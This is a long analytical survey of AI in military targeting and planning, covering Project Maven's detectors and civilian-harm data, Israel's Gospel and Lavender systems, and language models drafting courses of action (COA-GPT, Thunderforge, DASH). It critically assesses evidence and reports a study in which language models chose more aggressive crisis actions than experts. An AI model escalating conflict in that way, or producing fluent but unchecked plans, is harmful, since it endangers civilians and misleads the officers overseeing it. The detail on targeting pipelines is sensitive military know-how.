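In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a very different figure for 2003, saying that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets. He was apparently describing targets planned before the invasion, not the work of reacting to urgent ones. The claimed saving therefore depends heavily on which part of the 2003 staff is the baseline.

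The claim is reasonable evidence that a small cell could run the whole process in an exercise, but it is not evidence that 20 people chose targets as well as 2,000 had.

Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time for checking the image, looking for civilians, choosing a weapon and approving the strike. Quick dismissals would leave more time for the rest, but the goal is hard to reconcile with careful review unless most candidates are easy to judge.

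### How accurate the detectors were

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, reports that its first detectors were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites later Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training images came disproportionately from deserts, and the detectors did worse elsewhere.

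These percentages usually appear without a test date, the number of images or a rate of false alarms, so they may not describe the detectors that units were using in 2025. They also don't show whether people should use a detector. Suppose a large set of images contains 100 tanks, and take the figures to mean that the detector finds 60 of them and an analyst who looks at every image finds 84:

| How the search is done | Tanks found |
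|---|---|
| The analyst has time for a tenth of the images and has no detector | About 8 |
| The detector searches everything and the analyst checks only what it marks | 60 at most |
| Both search everything, and their misses are unrelated | About 94 |

The detector is worse than the analyst but still extremely useful when there are too many images to look at. The last row is optimistic, because a well-camouflaged tank is hard for both to see. The second row is probably closest to how the platform saves labour. In that arrangement, human reviewers can remove false alarms but can't recover the 40 tanks the detector missed, because nobody looks at those images. The same would apply to anything else the detector was supposed to mark, such as civilian vehicles near a target.

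Probasco reports that operators switched off some detectors when they noticed that accuracy had fallen. This is a kind of override, and it is more informative than rejecting a single detection. But it depends on operators noticing the errors, which is easier when a detector marks shadows as trucks than when it misses real trucks.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving a 35-year-old farm worker called Barakat home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws partly on Manson's book, reports that most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected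 a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After the broadcaster NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Manson's account is accurate, the observers had missed the vehicle, and the commander would probably not have attacked it at that moment without the software's detection. RAID's developers had earlier described a prediction that changed a commander's decision, but in a simulated battle.

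The software seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it, which was the important question. Barisha would have counted as a success in a test of detection accuracy. The case also can't be classified as automation bias, because it is unclear what else the commander saw or heard before he ordered the attack. He may have relied on the detection alone, or other information may have misled him.

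### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In Somalia, the military installed it at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The developers had first trained the detectors on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

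Shabibi compared Airwars's records for the two years before and after the software arrived. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its records from official statements, local and international news, photographs, social media and documents released under freedom of information law. The first, second and fourth rows below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the news site Bot Mutiny. The third row follows from the first two.

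| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so reflect more deaths per strike. The evidence that strikes became more likely to harm civilians is weak. If strikes are independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the last row about a quarter of the time.

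Shabibi acknowledges that factors other than AI contributed to the rise in civilian deaths, though the headline of the Intercept investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), could be read as a claim about cause. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors.

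The kind of target also changed. An analyst told Vice that US forces had begun attacking the military capacity of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, as well as its leaders. This change alone would produce more strikes.

The timing also counts against Maven as the main cause. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) dates the start of the escalation, which tripled the annual rate of attacks, to April 2017. That was eight months before the software arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period already includes part of the increase.

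A different baseline reverses the result for deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports Airwars totals of 276 strikes and ground operations in Trump's first term, with at least 134 alleged civilian deaths, or about 0.49 per operation. The totals for his two predecessors are 67 operations and at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, or about 0.88 per operation. These totals include ground raids and may rest on a looser standard of evidence than Shabibi's, but they make it difficult to argue that strikes became deadlier once Maven was in use.

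Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data. The investigation also linked civilian casualties to policy, specifically the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of harm commanders could accept, but it didn't isolate the effect of those rules either.

Maven could still have contributed. Shabibi notes that one would expect more strikes from a program meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. Looser rules and faster detection could also have reinforced each other, since finding twice as many vehicles matters more when a commander needs less evidence to strike one. But the early detectors were often poor, although they may have done better in Somalia, where their training footage came from. The data are consistent with Maven having had a moderate effect or none.

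The number of civilian deaths to be explained is in dispute, and the official figures do little to resolve it. In March 2019, US Africa Command claimed that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*). But a command document obtained by The Intercept (2019) listed 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018, two of which the command had judged credible. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167.

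The claim that Maven protects civilians is no better supported. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, made in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, and it may not always know. In February 2024, US forces carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and a military official later said that Maven had helped select targets. One strike, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military acknowledged that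 it had probably killed him, but according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language report, it could not say whether it had used AI in that strike.

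## Israeli target-generation systems, 2021–2025

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) built software that came closer to nominating targets than Maven did. Maven's detectors marked objects such as vehicles, and soldiers decided whether to nominate them. One IDF program suggested buildings to attack, and another reportedly scored people as suspected militants. The IDF used such software in Gaza during an 11-day war in 2021, then on a much larger scale after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

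Most of the public evidence comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The IDF disputes much of what they said and has not published records that would settle the dispute.

### Recommending, ranking, scheduling and approving

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other physical sites. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. A former military leader told the Post that one algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. He said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vetted each recommendation, and a senior officer added those that passed to the target bank, a list of targets for later attack.

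*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, reports that the program of that name gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The program learned which features known militants shared, then looked for them in everyone else. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score. Such scores only rank people until someone sets a threshold and nominates everyone above it as a target.

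Fire Factory schedules strikes on targets that people have already approved. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), it calculates munition loads, sets priorities, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a timetable. IEMed (2025) dates the system's first use in combat to 2021. The program cannot add a target, but its priorities could affect which targets aircraft hit first. There seems to be no public account of how it sets those priorities.

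According to the IDF (2024, updated October 2026), an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike.

The IDF denies that either the Gospel or Lavender selects targets on its own, but says that the Gospel suggests objects for analysts to investigate, which amounts to a recommendation. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that the IDF spokesperson had gone further in November 2023, saying that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

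### Two accounts of Lavender

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. Their main claims and the IDF's replies are these:

| | Unnamed officers | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | As many as 37,000 | Lavender is a database, and a person's presence in it is not enough to make him a target |
| Errors | About 10% | Gives no rate, but says its tools reduce errors |
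| Review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some commanders | Commanders assess each strike individually, with no approval by category |

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also said that it used no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that Abraham obtained footage of. An officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who headed the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. Lavender might be only the name of the database, with separate software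 doing the scoring. In that case, the lecture would be consistent with the IDF's description of Lavender, but not with its broader denial, unless the IDF had stopped using the scoring software by 2024.

The Post's sources also described Lavender's scores. An April 2025 New York Times report, based on interviews with nine senior Israeli and American security officials, found that Israel had used AI to create lists of potential targets for air strikes, according to Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. The three publications may have shared some sources, since most of their interviewees were anonymous, but the existence of some scoring or listing software now seems well supported.

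The length of the reviews is less certain. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the IDF cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the prediction. The 20-second reviews could have been typical of one unit, or of junior targets during a few weeks. The IDF's reply describes what its procedures require, which does not establish what analysts did in October 2023. The accounts of short reviews come from a handful of officers, too few to show how common such reviews were when the target centre alone had about 300 soldiers working around the clock.

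The reports agree more closely on the limit for civilian deaths. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, also put it at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times reported 20. One of Abraham's sources said that the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio had been one civilian for a high-level militant.

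Abraham's sources disagree about timing. Some said the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war. Another said mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If he was right, much of that bombing came before officers had that permission.

It is also unclear how many of the 37,000 people the IDF attacked. The IDF struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, so it cannot have attacked most of the 37,000 individually in that time.

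### How errors grow with the list

The 10% error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names. Abraham describes the check in one place as testing whether people were affiliated with Hamas and in another as testing whether they belonged to its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers. One source said the training data for "Hamas operative" included employees of its Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, the share of people on the list who weren't fighters was higher than 10%.

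At a fixed error rate, a longer list contains more wrong nominations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the names on every list are wrong. A careful review takes two hours per name and catches 80% of the wrong ones. A 20-second review checks only that the person is male, so it catches the 10% of wrong names that belong to women.

| Names | Wrong names | Careful review: hours | Wrong names left | Short review: hours | Wrong names left |
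|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 2 | 0.6 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 6 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 56 | 900 |

Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could carefully review 100 names a day, so 10,000 names would take them 100 days. With the short review, they could finish all 10,000 in under three hours but would leave 900 wrong names on the list.

The short review missed so many mistakes because analysts listened for a male voice on the phone without finding out who was now using it. One officer told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

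A fixed rate is also optimistic, because commanders usually get a longer list by lowering the threshold. Imagine a million adults, of whom 20,000 are militants:

| Threshold | People marked | Militants | Civilians | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 25% |

Doubling the length of the list produces five times as many wrong names. The program has still wrongly marked only about 0.5% of the 980,000 civilians, so it would look very accurate by that measure.

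A 10% error rate measured at one threshold would not have applied at another, and the threshold may have changed in Gaza. The same officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the program began marking police and civil defence workers.

The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even counting the smaller group Islamic Jihad, which Lavender also covered, the system would have had to find nearly every militant in the territory with few mistakes. More likely, the error rate was higher at that list size, or the list used a broader definition of a militant.

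### What commanders chose and what the software changed

Before the war, the IDF reserved attacks on people in their homes for senior militants, and officers built a separate case against each one. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the IDF made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. This decision required tens of thousands of names. Commanders also decided how much evidence to require, how many civilians a strike could kill, and whether to attack people at home.

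The pressure to produce more targets also came from people. Officers told Abraham that superiors shouted at them for more targets, and a member of the IDF's target-production unit told +972 that staff believed "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, concludes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that any failure to distinguish civilians from fighters must be blamed solely on human choices. Sylvia also notes that fixed limits on civilian deaths have a precedent in American practice in Iraq and Afghanistan.

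Some of the officers' behaviour resembles automation bias but may have been obedience. Abraham's sources said that superiors essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Officers who skipped a check for that reason were following policy, whether or not they trusted the system.

The software still seems to have changed how people made decisions. One source said he had once decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision and said such decisions "were not made at high levels". Software that could track hundreds of people at once let a fairly junior officer affect far more lives than he could have by preparing cases one at a time.

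Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so senior commanders could not have treated the algorithm's findings with extra caution.

Estimates of civilian deaths could have had a similar effect. A soldier told the Post that in a campaign against about 50 buildings, his unit estimated the number of people in a district from phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

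Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and phone data indicate that 2,000 remain. The estimated share remaining is 20%, so the light is green. If another 2,000 people are there without working phones, many of them children, the true figure is 40%. A building full of displaced families could also hold far more people than the district average suggests. This account concerns only one unit, and the IDF says it bases its estimates on all reasonably available information.

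*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The legal case seems much stronger against the use Abraham describes than against the use the IDF describes, in which analysts treat the database only as a starting point for their own research.

### Did the software drive the bombing?

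In Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, Sylvia explains that the IDF built its target bank because Israel had run out of targets in earlier wars. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, imagined having 80,000 targets before a war and adding 1,500 a day during it. Two people familiar with the 2023 campaign told the Post that the Gospel refilled the bank when it ran low, which allowed the bombing to continue without interruption.

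The days and targets struck below are +972's figures, and the daily rates follow from them.

| War | Days | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The IDF first used the Gospel in 2021, but the system did not by itself produce a heavier bombing campaign. The IDF struck fewer targets per day that year than in 2012. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the system had generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year in the past. Yet +972's sources said the air force had no targets of military value left after ten days. Either many of the new targets had little value, or Kochavi and the sources were counting different things.

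The rate of Israeli strikes jumped in 2023, when the policy had also changed. On 9 October the IDF's spokesperson said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". In the first five days, Israel struck 2,687 targets, or about 537 a day. The IDF classed half of them as power targets, a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence officers told +972 that such strikes were meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force said that every attack had a legitimate military target. The Gospel may have helped link some of the tower blocks to Hamas, but finding them did not require machine learning.

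Over the next 30 days the average fell to about 410 a day. Because the army started with targets from its existing bank, the Gospel probably did more to prolong the bombing than to start it. Software may also have helped fill the bank before the war.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, combines the two arguments. He argues that Israel's leaders wanted mass bombing, and that AI supplied the targets and made the strikes look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster hostile to Israel, summarizes +972's findings in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, which describes a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the bombing. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not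 5,000 and said that he did not care about targets. If this is accurate, Netanyahu was demanding more strikes before the software had refilled the target bank.

Amy Neustein defended the use of Lavender in a 2026 opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises. She argued that Israel needed to work quickly because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and foreign governments wanted a shorter war, and that relying only on manual checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. The IDF likewise told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians. Neither claim comes with a comparison of strikes that used the software and similar strikes that did not.

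The evidence best supports the view that leaders chose the policy and the software made it easier to sustain. Under the pre-war rules, most of the people Lavender listed would not have qualified for an attack in their homes, however quickly the program produced their names. Without such software, the army could still have bombed towers, but it would have struggled to name and locate tens of thousands of junior militants. The number of strikes the software added is unknown.

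Data on computing use are limited evidence of AI's role in target selection. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the war. The IDF was using far more commercial AI, but the figure doesn't show how much of it went into choosing targets, and the peak came months after the opening bombardment.

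Outsiders would need the IDF's own logs to verify the error rate, the review times or the number of recommendations that analysts rejected. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no reply when it published *Gaza* later that year. The IDF itself may not have complete answers. Sylvia cites a claim in +972's reporting that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If that is true, nobody was systematically checking whether the dead included the person Lavender had marked, or whether that person had been a militant.

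## Language models that draft courses of action, 2023–2026

The Gospel and Maven's detectors find targets, but a staff still has to work out how its forces should fight. Since about 2023, researchers have tried using language models for this work. These models write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Given a description of a mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, a model continues it with text that reads like a plan.

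SOCAP could use only the operations its builders had entered, but it checked the preconditions of each one. A language model can attempt almost any problem described in words, but its plan may include steps whose preconditions have not been met, such as a brigade sailing from a port it never reached.

### How COA-GPT writes a plan

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a system they built at the US Army Research Laboratory. It used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, and a related model that also accepted images. They did not retrain either model but put everything specific to the task in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers.

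The objective in the prompt was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize a place called Lion East. The prompt described the terrain in a few sentences, with coordinates for four bridges, and listed every unit on both sides with its type and exact position. The doctrine was three short notes that did little more than name the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks.

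The model had to return a name for the plan, an overview, and one order for each friendly unit. It could order a unit only to go to a point, fighting whatever it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The program drew the plan on a map, and the user could ask in ordinary English for changes, after which the model wrote a new version. Once the user approved a plan, the program simulated it and reported the results, but in these tests the model never used those results to revise a plan.

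The overview had to explain why the plan was feasible, why its risks were acceptable, and how it differed from the alternatives. A staff would normally establish these things by wargaming the plan, but the model generated both the plan and its justification before anyone had tested the plan.

The sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich gave the model as a template in their published prompt contains two errors of their own. The order for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's identification number, and another order uses a command that is not one of the two allowed. A simple program could catch both errors, but it would be much harder to write one that detects when a valid order sends the tanks over the wrong bridge.

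### Scores in a modified StarCraft II

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in an adapted version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The friendly force had 16 units and the enemy had 17. The game's built-in program moved enemy units to fixed positions at the three main crossings, where they fired at anything in range. One enemy aviation unit instead flew a fixed patrol. Each friendly unit followed its single order until the battle ended.

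| Method | Orders | Trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, text only, no feedback | One per unit, at the start | 5 plans, 10 runs each | Higher than earlier AI programs |
| COA-GPT with a map image, no feedback | One per unit, at the start | 5 plans, 10 runs each | About the same as earlier AI programs |
| Best version, with human feedback | One per unit, at the start | 5 plans, 10 runs each | 3.4% below the human expert |
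| Human expert | Continuous, by mouse and keyboard | 15 games | Highest |

The earlier programs had learned the game by trial and error, and one needed 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT needed no such training and wrote a plan in seconds, which is an advantage when the forces or the terrain change. Goecks and Waytowich did not measure how long a human staff would take on the same problem.

The 3.4% gap is weak evidence that the model planned nearly as well as the expert. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan gave similar results, and the effective sample was closer to five plans than to 50 battles. The scoring was also odd. A side gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed, so a unit that crossed and was then destroyed left its side's score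 unchanged. Goecks and Waytowich list no points for taking Lion East, the stated objective.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than any method it was compared with, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because its units could not receive new orders during the battle. That seems likely, but a commander choosing between the two plans would still want to know about the losses, which are mostly not visible in the total score.

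The researchers gave the same two instructions as human feedback on every plan. The first was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation. The second was to send only the scout unit to one bridge and split the other ground units into two groups, each heading for one of the enemy's artillery units. A person had therefore supplied most of the plan, so the higher scores show only that the model could turn an officer's outline into orders, much as CADET had done, and not that it could find a good outline itself.

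This test left out several problems that a campaign planner would face. The model was given the position of every enemy unit, and the enemy never changed its plan. The test did not involve supplying fuel, waiting for ships or deciding whether Lion East was worth taking. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old as of 2026, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably write a better plan for the river crossing, but this would show little about campaign planning unless the test changed too. Goecks and Waytowich wanted later simulations to include enemy commanders with their own intentions and strategies.

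### Plans that read well and fail

A language model can describe an impossible plan as fluently as a possible one. In an invented example, a model drafts a strike by 12 aircraft that each need five tonnes of fuel in flight, and assigns two tankers that can supply 25 tonnes each. The aircraft need 60 tonnes but the tankers can supply only 50, so two aircraft will run short. An officer could easily miss this because nothing in the prose looks wrong.

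Ordinary software is good at finding such errors if the plan is in a form it can read. One sensible arrangement is for the model to draft the plan and for a scheduling program or simulation to check it, returning any failures for revision. This catches only the kinds of errors that the program or simulation covers.

Another fault is that small changes in the input can alter the plan. The plan should change if a commander asks for speed instead of few casualties, but not if the same units are listed in a different order. The plan can also vary when the wording is identical. Goecks and Waytowich attribute most of the variation in COA-GPT's scores to differences between the plans that the model wrote for the same problem. A staff that requested only one plan would not see this variation.

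*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Both played a government in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on individual actions. The models' choices could be more aggressive, and they shifted with changes to the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models simulated a discussion among the players, the players agreed with each other far too readily.

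Newer models may be more or less aggressive, so those results are not a reliable guide to models in 2026. The discussions are still a useful warning for anyone who wants to use several copies of a model as a staff, because a simulated staff that never disagrees is poor at finding faults in a plan.

Models can also produce options that differ mainly in name. In this invented set, the model has met a request for three courses of action:

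| Name | Main attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Hammer | First brigade over the north bridge at dawn | Second brigade over the south bridge at dawn |
| Swift Envelopment | First brigade over the north bridge at dawn | Second brigade over the south bridge two hours later |
| Steady Advance | First brigade over the north bridge at dawn | Second brigade follows over the same bridge |

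If the enemy destroys the north bridge overnight, the main attack fails in all three options. A staff could detect this shared weakness by comparing the options' routes, forces and assumptions instead of their descriptions. COA-GPT's instructions required the options to differ significantly, but its experiments used requests for one plan at a time, so they did not test whether the model could do this.

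### Thunderforge

On 5 March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system that would apply language models to larger problems than a river crossing. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI would supply the agents, programs that use language models to carry out a series of steps. Microsoft would supply language models, and the defence company Anduril would supply its Lattice software. US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive the system first.

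Defense One (2025) lists Thunderforge's intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes agents that would simulate war games and "refine proposed courses of action". Thunderforge was therefore meant to revise plans based on how they performed, a step missing from COA-GPT's tests.

In June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff plans against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said it would be the first time the staff had used online AI tools for this (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025)). There seems to be no public account of the plans Thunderforge produced there or whether the staff adopted any.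 The project is the most direct American attempt to use language models for campaign design, but its effect on commanders' decisions is unknown.

The Defense Innovation Unit has since paid for narrower tools. In February 2026 it gave Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs prototype contracts for software to forecast what forces will need in a large war and to help logisticians compare courses of action. *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* (Jamison, 2026) quotes an official who said that logisticians lacked the resources to generate and analyse several options. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on another tool built from agents, for which "within seconds" is a goal rather than a test result, and on continuing concerns about how to govern such software.

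### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than the Thunderforge project has. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where software developers worked beside the officers who direct aircraft in battle. Some of the tools used language models, but the published accounts do not separate their results from those of other software.

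| Experiment | Main figures published |
|---|---|
| First, June 2025 | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
| Second, August 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many as people alone produced |
| Third, September 2025 | Up to 90% faster, with 97% of the best tool's options usable, compared with 48% of people's |

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, gave the figure for the first experiment in an interview in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports the figures for the second.

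According to an official Department of War account, two companies at the second experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review those for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. In practice, a program would have to choose the few options the officer saw, and that choice could influence the decision more than all the options it left out.

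The same account describes the software as about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the account estimates that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 solutions to a problem would be invalid. The title of The War Zone's article, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, also refers to hallucinations, in which a model produces false or irrelevant output.

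The third experiment came closest to drafting courses of action. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, working with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. The problems included long-range strikes, moving aircraft to new bases, and jamming. The tools had to account for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the make-up of each force. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the software took less than one.

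These figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team developing the capability, and an Air Force public affairs office published them. Henley does not say how many operators and problems were involved, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. CADET's developers had at least disguised their plans before showing them to judges.

Comparing 97% with 48% favours the software, because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. It is also strange that trained operators produced unusable plans more than half the time. They may have been working under unusual pressure, or the judges may have failed plans for small errors in fuel and timing. In the second case, the result would resemble JUDGE's, where the computer won largely because it was better at arithmetic. The speeds do not quite agree either, since cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves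 nearly two minutes. They may come from different tools or tasks.

The headline figures compare software with people, so they do not test whether people and software together outperform either alone, as Frost expects. Ashley Nguyen, a first lieutenant who took part, said some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, a more modest description than the 97% figure. If operators usually started from the software's draft, it probably influenced their final plans, even when they changed much of it.

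Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in the third experiment. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment called MASH, which combined tools from the first three events. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* reports that members of the Space Force took part and four allied countries observed. The analysis was still under way in July, but Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions (Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

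Another two-week DASH followed, which Henley (2026) described on 8 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a Space Force officer led the crew, and a government-owned program let competing companies' tools run in the same test. If a tool passes, the Air Force intends to move it onto the classified networks its operators use. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that on 30 November a senior Air Force official still spoke of AI transforming war games in the years to come.

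### Ammunition and air tasking

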